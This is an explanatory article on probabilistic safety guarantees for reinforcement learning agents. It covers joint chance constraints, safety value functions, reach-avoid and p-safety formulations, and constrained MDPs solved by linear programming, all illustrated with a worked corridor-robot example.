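# Probabilistic safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents and their relation to constrained Markov decision processes

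## Learned policies and what a safety guarantee asserts

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or control software, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. An agent can earn a high total reward and still crash occasionally, so safe reinforcement learning, a branch of the field, adds a separate requirement on crashes. A probabilistic safety guarantee is a requirement of this kind, under which an agent that follows a given policy stays out of a set of unsafe states with at least a stated probability.

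The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Control theorists call the same model a controlled Markov process. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that they call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, and use costs instead of rewards.

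A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It can be deterministic or randomised, and it can depend on the current state alone or on the whole history. In current work it is usually a neural network. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the number of steps is the horizon. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each action under the policy and by each transition probability.

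The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Many formulations also multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the horizon is infinite, and it favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Discounting is unnecessary when the horizon is short and fixed, so γ can be 1.

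When the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, dynamic programming can compute the best policy. Reinforcement learning is used when the learner has only experience to go on. The algorithm runs the current policy and records what happens. Value-based methods estimate the expected return from each state. After every step, they move that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the agent then prefers actions that lead to high estimates. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly, so that actions which preceded better-than-expected returns become more likely. With either method, the algorithm then repeats the process with the altered policy, learning that an action is bad mostly by trying it.

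### A robot in a corridor

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a corridor in 10 steps and chooses before each step whether to go slow or fast. A slow step earns a reward of 1 and causes a fall with probability 0.001, while a fast step earns 2 and causes a fall with probability 0.02. The robot gets the reward only if it doesn't fall on that step. A fall is permanent, so "fallen" is an absorbing state, and the robot earns nothing more once it is there. The operator requires the robot to cross without falling with probability at least 0.95.

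If the robot always goes slow, it survives all ten steps with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.990. If it always goes fast, that probability drops to 0.98^10, or about 0.817.

| Policy | Expected return | Probability of no fall | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 9.95 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Always fast | 17.93 | 0.817 | 0.183 |

An algorithm that maximises expected return will choose to go fast at every step, because this yields nearly twice the return of going slow, even after subtracting the reward lost to falls. The slow policy meets the safety requirement, with a failure probability of about 0.01 against the permitted 0.05. A robot that chooses its speed by tossing a fair coin before each step avoids failure with probability about 0.900, which is between the other two policies but still below the required 0.95.

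In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid in simulation to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 m and to crawl with its base and head below 0.2 m. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, produced policies that broke these height limits. Their own method, which treats the limit as a constraint, respected it and achieved the same task reward. Penalising each violation in PPO's reward worked about as well in the squatting task when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In their drone experiments, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

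The rule that a step earns reward only if the robot survives it removes any incentive to fail on purpose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show how this incentive can arise in a one-step example with two actions. One has zero cost and always fails; the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required safety probability is only 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost deliberately chooses the failing action half the time. Similarly, their simulated delivery robot, required to reach its target with probability 0.6, sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. They argue that this is senseless where failure is irreversible, since an aircraft's low fuel use doesn't matter if it crashes. In the corridor, the robot still has a reason to use up its failure allowance, because fast steps earn more, but it gains nothing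 from the fall itself.

### The safety probability and its conditions

The safety probability of a policy is the probability that the whole trajectory stays in the safe set up to the horizon. One minus that number is the failure probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a definition. Write S_t for the state at time t, T for the horizon and δ for the failure probability that the operator will tolerate. A policy is (1 − δ)-safe if and only if

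P(S_t is in the safe set for every t = 0, 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the corridor T is 10 and δ is 0.05. The slow policy is 0.95-safe and the fast one is not.

The words "for every t" require the robot to stay upright through the whole crossing with probability at least 0.95. A robot that is still standing survives its next fast step with probability 0.98, which is above 0.95. A rule that checked each step separately would therefore pass the always-fast policy, although the robot falls in nearly one crossing out of five. Control theorists call the stricter requirement, which covers all the time steps together, a joint chance constraint.

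A safety probability such as 0.95 means little unless we also know the set of states to avoid, the horizon, the starting states, the assumptions about the dynamics, and whether the guarantee covers training or only the finished policy.

People choose the unsafe set, and the guarantee covers only what they include in it. For a walking policy, Mestres and colleagues defined safety by the height of the robot's base (at least 0.67 m), limits on its roll and pitch, and a centre of pressure inside the support polygon of its feet. A humanoid could meet all these conditions and still walk into a bystander. Researchers also disagree on the general definition of safety. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list one definition on which a safe agent never reaches states that humans have labelled unsafe, and another on which it can always get back to the states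 it has visited, so that reversible errors are acceptable. The (1 − δ)-safe policy fits the first definition. Being in the safe set now is not enough, because the agent may leave it later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set from a smaller "feasible" set of states from which the policy stays safe afterwards. A car heading for a wall at full speed leaves the feasible set some time before it hits the wall and leaves the safe set.

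The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. The slow robot's safety probability stays above 0.95 for 51 steps and drops below it at the 52nd. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) distinguishes two cases for an infinite horizon. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the safety probability is the probability of reaching that region safely. Otherwise, it is zero. Systems with additive Gaussian noise fall into the second case because an arbitrarily large disturbance eventually occurs. So for many physical systems, no controller can guarantee 95 percent safety without a time limit.

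Papers also differ in how they treat the trajectory's starting state. Laurenti and Lahijanian take the worst state in a set of possible starting states, whereas Chen and colleagues average over a distribution of them. Suppose a policy is safe with probability 0.99 from nine out of ten equally likely starting positions and with probability 0.60 from the tenth. Its average safety probability is 0.951, so it meets a requirement of 0.95 on average but fails it in the worst case.

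The corridor calculation also assumes that the dynamics, here the two fall probabilities, are known. If the floor is slightly wetter than the designer thought and a slow step ends in a fall with probability 0.006, the always-slow policy is safe with probability 0.942 and misses the target. Laurenti and Lahijanian assume a known transition law that varies smoothly with state and action. Chen and colleagues don't assume a known transition law and learn from sampled trajectories, but they still assume that the robot will later meet the same dynamics that generated the samples. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator, with random variation in friction, disturbances and sensor errors, before moving them to hardware. A safety probability estimated in the simulator applies to the policy there, not necessarily on hardware.

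### Training or the finished policy

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the field's goal as satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. Many methods fall short of this goal. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), methods that treat safety as a soft constraint typically offer assurance only asymptotically, or in expectation once training has converged. In experiments reported in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the running count of violations under a standard algorithm rose and then flattened because the policy learned to avoid them. Those early violations are acceptable in simulation, but on a physical robot they can cause damage before the policy learns to avoid them. In the same experiments, a valid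 safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous actions, kept the agent safe throughout.

Some theorems do cover the learning period. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that if each update uses enough episodes and the current policy appears to meet the constraint, the next policy meets it with high probability. Under the assumptions stated in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), the paper's algorithm selects only trial runs whose safety level stays at or above 1 − ε at every moment.

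A guarantee that each policy used during training is acceptably safe is much weaker than a guarantee that training will pass without an accident, which is what anyone with a single expensive robot wants. If every policy that the corridor robot uses during training is 0.95-safe, and training takes 1,000 crossings, the guarantee permits 50 falls on average. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the conditions of their theory, including the number of sampled trajectories per update.

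### Safety probability and confidence

A second probability appears in most of these results, and it is not about the robot at all. Compare two sentences:

- A robot that follows this policy crosses the corridor without a fall with probability at least 0.95.
- The procedure that derived the previous sentence from test crossings gives a true answer for at least 99 percent of the samples it could have drawn.

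The first sentence gives a safety probability, which reflects randomness in the robot's steps, while the second gives a confidence, which reflects randomness in the data. The confidence is needed because a policy can look safer in tests than it is. For example, a policy with a true safety probability of 0.93 will complete 20 test crossings without a fall about 23 percent of the time. More testing can raise the confidence, but it doesn't change the policy's safety probability.

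The two probabilities are easy to confuse because papers use the same symbol for different ones. Chen and colleagues use δ for the tolerated failure probability. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), δ instead sets the confidence, which is at least 1 − δ over the sampled disturbances. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) likewise uses one symbol for the probability that a trajectory violates the constraint and another for the confidence in that figure. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues can involve both probabilities, since its constraint may itself be a safety probability. The theorem bounds the constraint's violation, up to a margin for estimation error, for K successive updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ over the sampled trajectories.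 If δ̄ is 0.0001, this lower bound falls to 0.9 after a thousand updates, regardless of the safety probability in the constraint.

### Average cost and the chance of any failure

Most safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained MDP, which attaches a cost to undesirable states or actions and keeps the expected total cost within a budget, rather than constraining the safety probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and counts this one among the most popular. One reason is that an expected total cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so existing algorithms also apply to it. The joint chance constraint does not have that form, and most earlier work replaces it with an approximation or adds assumptions.

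Chen and colleagues object that a cost budget can allow a violation in every trajectory, provided that the violations are small enough on average. The corridor shows a milder version of the problem. If the robot takes five slow steps and then five fast ones, its probability of being upright, averaged over the 11 moments from start to finish, is 0.97. Although this average is higher than the required 0.95, the robot's probability of crossing without a fall is only 0.90. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the general point that a suitable level of average safety is necessary but not sufficient for a (1 − δ)-safe policy.

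Cost budgets can still serve this purpose. Mestres and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strict budget implies the probabilistic constraint, although the two are not equivalent. Their theory covers the safety probability directly, but when they tried to train on it, learning tended to stall, possibly because a single "safe" or "unsafe" signal for a whole trajectory is so sparse. They trained on a cumulative cost instead. Many practitioners likewise have good tools for limiting an average, but their employer, regulator or customer wants to know how likely the robot is to fall at all. Can a method that limits average cost guarantee a bound on the probability of any failure, and if so, under what conditions and with how much loss of performance?

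## The probability of staying safe as a value function

When the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming can calculate a policy's safety probability from every state without simulation. A small change to the calculation also gives the safest policy. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, derive both results for systems whose state combines a discrete mode, such as which heater is on, with continuous quantities, such as temperatures. They first rewrite such a system as a controlled Markov process, so the derivation carries over to MDPs in general.

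### A product instead of a sum

Call the safe set A, and let the indicator 1_A(x) equal 1 if the state x lies in A and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the indicators along a trajectory gives 1 if the agent stayed in A throughout, and a single unsafe state turns the product into 0. The expectation of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

P(S_t is in A for every t = 0, 1, …, T) = E[1_A(S_0) · 1_A(S_1) · … · 1_A(S_T)].

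An ordinary return adds one term per step, whereas these terms multiply. Backward calculation works all the same. Let V_t(x) be the probability of staying in A from time t until the horizon, given that the state at time t is x. At the horizon only the present state matters, so V_T(x) = 1_A(x). At any earlier time the agent must be in A now and must then stay in A from wherever it lands next. By the Markov property, the past has no further influence on where that is, which gives

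V_t(x) = 1_A(x) · E[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) | S_t = x],

where the policy supplies the action. Repeating this from t = T − 1 down to t = 0 yields V_0, the safety probability from every starting state at once. In reinforcement learning, a function that assigns each state its expected return is a value function, and V_t has the same role here.

To find the safest policy, take the best available action at each state instead of the policy's own:

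V*_t(x) = 1_A(x) · max over actions a of E[V*_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) | S_t = x, a].

Optimising one step at a time still gives the highest overall safety probability, because raising V_{t+1} at any state can never lower V_t. An agent that is still safe at time t + 1 should therefore continue in the safest way, whatever it did before. Abate and colleagues prove that V*_0 is the highest safety probability any Markov policy (one that depends only on the current state and time) can achieve, and that an agent achieves it by taking a maximising action at every step. They call such a policy maximally safe. One always exists when the agent has finitely many actions. With a continuum of actions, policies might approach the best value without reaching it, and the paper gives a compactness condition that rules this out.

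In the corridor, V is 0 for a fallen robot, so we only need to calculate it for the upright state. The table shows the last three steps, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards.

| Steps left | Go slow now | Go fast now | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.980 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998 | 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.979 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.999 × 0.998 = 0.997 | 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.978 | 0.997 |

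Moving slowly gives the higher probability of staying safe in every round, so after ten rounds V* is 0.990, the same as for the always-slow policy. To evaluate a fixed policy, we skip the comparison between actions. A robot that takes five slow steps and then five fast ones has values of 0.980, 0.960 and 0.941 with one, two and three steps left, and 0.899 at the entrance.

### Starting states that are safe enough

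Some policy achieves a safety probability of at least 1 − δ from state x exactly when V*_0(x) ≥ 1 − δ. Abate and colleagues call the set of such states the maximal probabilistic safe set. In the corridor, the upright start belongs to this set at level 0.95 and narrowly at 0.99, but not at 0.995. No policy achieves 0.995 from that start, so an operator who wants that level has to change the robot or the floor.

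A maximally safe policy has the highest probability of staying safe from every starting state at once. It is therefore the safest policy whether the operator averages this probability over starting states or takes its lowest value, although the choice affects the reported number.

The usual example is heating. In *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Amin, Abate and colleagues (2006) simulated an ordinary thermostat that switches the heater on below 70 °F and off above 80 °F. In any given minute, the heater obeyed a switching command with probability 0.8. Some simulated temperatures left the 70–80 °F range, partly because of this delay and partly because of random disturbances. The thermostat could probably be improved, since it waits until the temperature reaches a limit before acting.

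The 2008 paper computes the safest policy for two rooms, each with a heater, when only one heater can run at a time. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes, while the air outside is at 6 °C. A command to change heaters works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system into the wrong mode with probability 0.1. The maps show nested regions of starting temperatures for safety probabilities from 0.5 to 0.97, which shrink as the required probability rises. The regions are lopsided because an unheated room cools, which makes a cool start riskier than a warm one. In the simulations, the trajectories that left the range had started near its edge. The safest action for given temperatures barely changed over time except in the last few steps, so a fixed rule would have been nearly as safe as the full time-dependent policy.

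The same problem can be written in terms of failure by assigning each unsafe state a cost of 1 and taking the maximum cost along the trajectory instead of the product. The expected maximum is the failure probability. Its recursion sets W_t(x) to 1 outside A and, inside A, to the smallest expected value of W_{t+1} over all actions. Abate and colleagues show that W_t = 1 − V_t at every step. With one, two and three steps left in the corridor, W is 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Taking the maximum counts each fall once, while a sum would be far larger for a robot that fell on its second step than for one that fell on its last.

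### When the safest policy does nothing useful

Reward doesn't appear in the recursion. If the corridor robot could also stand still at no risk, the recursion would select that action at every step, giving a safety probability of 1, and the robot would never cross. Even without that option, the safest policy uses less than half of the failure probability that the operator permits. A robot that goes slow for eight steps and fast for the last two still crosses safely with probability 0.953, and its expected return is 11.81, compared with 9.95 for the safest policy.

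This is not a problem in the heating example, where the only task is to keep the temperature in range. For other cases, Abate and colleagues suggest adding the accumulated cost to the state. To limit wear on the heaters, for instance, one could count the switches so far and treat any state with too many as unsafe. This adds one variable to the state and caps the cost rather than minimising it. They leave optimising performance under a safety constraint to future work.

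Reach-avoid problems deal with the robot that won't move. The agent must now enter a target set K by the horizon and remain in A until it does. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write the probability of success as

E[ Σ_j 1_{A∖K}(S_0) · … · 1_{A∖K}(S_{j−1}) · 1_K(S_j) ],

where A∖K contains the safe states outside the target and j runs from 0 to T. A trajectory makes at most one of these terms non-zero, namely the term for its first arrival in K. The recursion is again short. The value is 1 in the target and 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else it is the largest expected next value that an action can give, except at the horizon, where it is 0 because time has run out.

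Under the reach-avoid formulation, standing still has a success probability of 0. Given a target at the far end and a deadline of ten steps or more, the robot walks there slowly and succeeds with probability 0.990. It still has no reason to hurry, because the formulation measures only whether the robot completes the task, not how well. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014) explain in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* that the formulation also covers the simpler problems. If every state counts as safe, only reaching K matters. This also gives the probability of staying in a set, which is one minus the probability of reaching its complement.

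### p-safety and the occupation operator

A delivery robot may have no natural deadline, so *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) drops the fixed horizon and stops the process when it first enters either a target set or a forbidden set. A policy is p-safe if the probability of reaching the forbidden set before the target is at most p. Wisniewski and Bujorianu introduced this concept with Sloth in a 2020 article on hybrid processes. Their 2017 and 2019 conference papers used potential theory, the mathematics of visits and exits, to give simple proofs about barrier certificates, which are functions that bound such a probability. A further paper with Boulougouris extended the certificates to Markov chains. *Safe Dynamic Programming* connects this work with the methods behind reinforcement learning.

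Let H be the set of states that are neither target nor forbidden, and fix a policy. The matrix Q holds the transition probabilities between states of H under that policy. Its rows may sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of leaving H on the next step. The entry of Q^n in row i and column j is the probability that the process, having started at i, is at j after n steps without having left H in between. Adding these up over all n gives

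G = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …,

whose entry for i and j is the expected number of visits to j before the process stops. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call G the occupation operator; it is also known as the Green operator.

Two quantities now follow from the same matrix. Let r(i) be the expected reward for one step from state i (the paper uses costs, which changes nothing here), and let k(i) be the probability that this step leads directly into the forbidden set. Then

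J = G r and F = G k,

where J is the expected return and F the probability of hitting the forbidden set before the target. The formula for F works because a process that stops on entry can enter the forbidden set at most once, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of an entry. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call F the safety function, a slightly confusing name for a function that should be small.

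For the corridor, let the state be the number of steps completed, with the far end as the target and "fallen" as the forbidden state. The sum of the first row of G is the expected number of steps the robot begins, which is 9.955 for the always-slow policy and 9.146 for the always-fast one. Multiplying this number by the fall probability per step gives F, and multiplying it by the expected reward per step gives J. A slow step has a fall probability of 0.001 and an expected reward of 0.999, so F is 0.010 and J is 9.95. A fast step has a fall probability of 0.02 and an expected reward of 1.96, so F is 0.183 and J is 17.93. These values match the first table of the corridor example, but this method doesn't require tracking a probability through ten multiplications.

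Because G = I + QG, the safety function also satisfies F = k + QF. This is the same kind of equation that ordinary dynamic programming solves for J, with k in place of the reward. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for F converges to the solution, and minimising over actions in each round leads to the safest policy. Wisniewski and Bujorianu also use G to argue that p-safe optimisation has no duality gap, meaning that the constraint on the failure probability can be replaced by a penalty in the objective, with the right weight, without changing the optimal value.

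All of this assumes that the process is transient on H, meaning it eventually leaves H for good. Otherwise, a robot that stood in the corridor forever would count as perfectly p-safe because it would never fall.

The paper's own example has five states. The process begins at a, b or c, always passes through a, and from there goes to either the goal or the forbidden state. Only the action chosen at a affects safety, so F is the same from all three states. If the controller takes the safer of the two actions at a, the policy is p-safe with p = 2/3. The choice at b affects only the cost, by making a high-cost detour through c more or less likely. Minimizing cost therefore never conflicts with maximizing safety in this example, whereas the corridor robot faces that conflict at every step.

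Enforcing p-safety means looking at whole trajectories, which takes a lot of computation in large state spaces. Wisniewski and Bujorianu propose a local substitute, q-relative safety, which requires that at every state of H the probability of stepping into the forbidden set be at most q times the probability of stepping into the target. With q = p/(1 − p), this condition implies p-safety. (They state the lemma in the opposite direction, but the proof supports this one.) The converse is false in the corridor. A robot at the entrance could fall on its next step but can't reach the target in one step, so no value of q satisfies the condition, although the always-slow policy fails only once in a hundred crossings. The substitute is useful only where every risky state also has some immediate chance of reaching the target.

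### Why the probability runs down over time

The recursion also explains why many systems have zero probability of staying safe forever, as Laurenti and Lahijanian observed for additive Gaussian noise. Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the agent does, the next step is unsafe with probability at least c. Each round of the recursion then multiplies the best possible value by at most 1 − c, so V*_0 is at most (1 − c)^T. For any positive c, this bound tends to zero as T grows. A robot that patrols the corridor indefinitely at slow speed is more likely than not to have fallen by its 693rd step.

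In the notation of Wisniewski and Bujorianu, transience makes Q^n shrink to zero, so the process eventually leaves H. If there is no target, it can only leave into the forbidden set, and the failure probability F is 1 from every state in H. A target lets the process leave H without failing, so F can be below 1 even without a deadline.

This argument holds only if the noise persists. If the robot's risk of a fall began at 0.001 and halved with every step, it would stay upright forever with probability 0.998. The noise does persist in the two heated rooms, whose temperatures receive a new Gaussian disturbance every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 °C. A controller that kept both rooms in range with probability 0.97 in each ten-hour period would keep them in range for 30 days with a probability of only about 0.11.

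### Many state variables

For a finite MDP, the recursion takes little computation as long as the states can be listed. Continuous states need an approximation, and the traditional one divides the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, two room temperatures require 10,000 grid points, four variables require 100 million, and eight require 10^16. According to *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026), this growth has largely confined classical methods to four or five state dimensions, unless the problem has special structure. An important advantage of grids, as Haesaert and colleagues explain, is that researchers have derived explicit bounds on their error that hold with certainty.

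Haesaert and colleagues replace the grid with random samples, using fitted value iteration. At each backward step, the algorithm draws random states and simulates several next states for each state and action. It averages the values of these next states, keeps the best action's average for each starting state, and fits a smooth function to the results. This function supplies the values for the next step. The error bounds are generally tighter than those for grids, but they hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

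Kariotoglou and colleagues turn the recursion into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. At each time step they look for a function that, at every state, is at least as large as the expected next value under every action. The true value function is the smallest such function, so minimising the candidate's total value across states recovers it exactly. To make the problem finite, they restrict the candidates to weighted sums of bell-shaped functions and impose the constraints only at randomly sampled state-action pairs. They use a theorem on sampled programs to determine how many pairs they need. In their tests, the solution violated the constraints on at most 5 percent of all pairs, with 99 percent confidence for each time step.

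The experiment used a simple system that drifts under Gaussian noise and has to reach a small box around the origin within five steps without leaving a larger box. For 100 random starting states, it compared the predicted success probability with the resulting policy's success rate in 100 simulated runs. The dimension in the table is the total number of state and input variables, and the time is how long it took to build and solve the program for one step.

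| Dimension | Bell-shaped functions | Sampled constraints | Mean difference, predicted and observed | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4,184 | 0.069 | 6 s |
| 6 | 500 | 20,184 | 0.104 | 135 s |
| 8 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 0.224 | 970 s |

An average error of 0.07 already exceeds the corridor's entire failure allowance of 0.05, and an error of 0.22 is far too large to be useful there. With all constraints in place, the method gives an upper bound on the best achievable success probability. If the bound is below 0.95, it usefully proves that no policy can meet a 0.95 requirement, but it can never show that some policy does. When the constraints are sampled, even the upper bound can fail in some cases.

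### Learning the probability from trajectories

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for rewards that add up, but a product of indicators is not a sum. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore add the time remaining to the state, make the target and avoid sets absorbing, and give a reward of 1 when time runs out if the agent is in the target. The expected return without discounting is then exactly the reach-avoid probability. The same method works for staying safe, as they had shown in an earlier conference paper. In the corridor, the robot receives a reward of 1 after the tenth step if it is still upright, and nothing before.

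Hoshino and Nakahira study systems in continuous time, where a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, replaces the step-by-step recursion. A neural network can be trained to satisfy such an equation by penalising the residual, which is the amount by which the network violates the equation at sampled points. Networks trained this way are called physics-informed. Hoshino and Nakahira combine this penalty with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network chooses actions and two others estimate their value. TD3 first learns from trajectories, and the weight on the residual penalty increases during training.

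Hoshino and Nakahira's first test has one state variable, which the controller can push up or down at limited speed while random noise also moves it. The goal is to reach 2 within two units of time. Pushing upwards is always best, and the exact probability has a known formula. They trained each method ten times. On its own, TD3 found a good policy every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately than the successful physics-informed runs. The purely physics-informed method failed in six runs, settling on nearly trivial functions that were badly wrong. The residuals in the failed runs were no larger than in the successful ones, so the training loss could not be used to detect the failures. The combined method found a near-optimal policy in all ten runs, with errors comparable to those of the successful physics-informed runs.

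The second test is a simulated car that has to reach a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. Its state has seven variables, including speed, steering angle and road friction, plus the remaining time. Training TD3 from starting states across this whole space didn't work because most attempts never reached the drift, so the researchers began near the target and widened the range of starting states later. Measured against simulated success rates, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.0657 for the TD3 policy from which the combined training started and 0.0586 after that training. The root-mean-square error therefore fell from about 0.26 to 0.24. The improvement came mainly from states far from TD3's usual trajectories, while TD3 alone was more accurate close to them. An error of 0.24 still allows a useful map of where the car can recover, but it would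 not support a claim of 95 percent safety.

The paper proves an error bound, which shows that the learned probability is close to the true success probability of the learned policy if the equation's residual and the mismatch at the boundary are small on average and the learned function is sufficiently smooth. The learned probability is close to the best achievable probability only if the learned policy is optimal. The bound contains a constant that depends on the equation and the shape of the domain, so a small residual alone doesn't give a usable limit on the error. The six failed runs suggest that this is a problem in practice. Hoshino and Nakahira used simulation to measure accuracy for the car.

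Simulation scales much better for the narrower problem of estimating the safety probability of one fixed policy from one starting state. The policy is run many times and the failures are counted, so the precision depends on the number of runs and not on the number of state variables. However, this does not give values for neighbouring states, which would be needed to choose a safer action.

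## Constrained Markov decision processes and Lagrangian duality

The safest policy in the corridor leaves most of the permitted failure probability unused. To find the highest return that the full 0.05 can buy, the operator can write the problem as a constrained MDP (CMDP). Kushwaha and colleagues take its definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c(s, a) for each state and action and a budget b, and asks for the policy π that

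maximises J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(S_t, A_t)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c(S_t, A_t)] ≤ b.

J is the expected return, as before, and C is the expected cumulative cost. The cost can be any quantity that adds up over time, such as energy, wear or minutes spent close to a person. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose a fall in the corridor has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, with no discounting. The robot can fall only once per crossing, so its expected cost equals its failure probability. The order of slow and fast steps doesn't affect that probability, but taking the fast steps last increases the expected return, because a robot that falls late has already collected most of its reward.

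| Fast steps at the end | Expected return | Probability of no fall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.90 | 0.9712 | 0.0288 |
| 2 | 11.81 | 0.9527 | 0.0473 |
| 3 | 12.70 | 0.9346 | 0.0654 |

Two fast steps leave a little of the budget unspent, and three exceed it.

### A linear program over visits

When the model is finite and known, a linear program solves the CMDP exactly. Its variables are expected visits, as in the occupation operator, but counted separately for each action. Let ρ(s, a) be this number for state s and action a, with a visit at time t counting γ^t. This is the policy's occupation measure. Each visit contributes its reward and its cost, so

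J = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and C = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a).

Both are linear in ρ, however complicated their dependence on the policy.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupation measure. The agent either starts in a state or arrives there from somewhere, so the visits have to balance. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ under action a′, then every policy satisfies, for each state s,

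Σ_a ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

Conversely, any non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) that satisfy these equations are the visits of some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′). The visits under this policy obey the same equations, and with γ < 1 the equations have only one solution for a fixed policy, so the visits must equal ρ(s, a). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through this derivation, concludes that memory can't improve the optimum, because even a policy that remembers its whole history has an occupation measure, and some policy that looks only at the current state reproduces it.

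The CMDP is now a linear program that maximises Σ ρr over ρ ≥ 0, subject to one balance equation per state and the budget Σ ρc ≤ b. Many authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. The budget b must then be multiplied by the same factor, which Kushwaha and colleagues omit from their program.

Without discounting, the expected number of visits can be infinite, so the theory needs extra conditions. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove under technical assumptions that if the linear program has a solution, its value is the constrained optimum and some randomised policy based only on the current state attains it. The corridor ends after ten steps, so the expected number of visits is finite even without discounting.

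Reward and cost must also share a discount factor, because the same ρ is used for both. A designer who discounts reward but not failures breaks this condition. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors. An efficient general method therefore probably doesn't exist. If the horizon is short and fixed, the designer can avoid the problem by including the time step in the state and multiplying the reward and cost at each step by their respective discounts.

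The program for the corridor has 20 variables. Let x_k be the probability that the robot is upright before step k and takes that step slowly, and y_k the probability that it is upright and takes the step fast. The balance equations are x_1 + y_1 = 1 and x_{k+1} + y_{k+1} = 0.999 x_k + 0.98 y_k. The objective is the sum of 0.999 x_k + 1.96 y_k over the ten steps, and the sum of 0.001 x_k + 0.02 y_k must not exceed 0.05.

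### Why the best policy tosses a coin

In the solution, the robot takes the first seven steps slowly, randomizes the eighth, and takes the last two fast. It is upright before the eighth step with probability 0.993, which is the sum of x_8 = 0.843 for a slow step and y_8 = 0.150 for a fast one. It therefore takes the eighth step fast with probability 0.150 / 0.993, or about 0.15. This brings its expected cost to exactly 0.05 and its expected return to about 11.95, compared with 11.81 if it takes only the last two steps fast.

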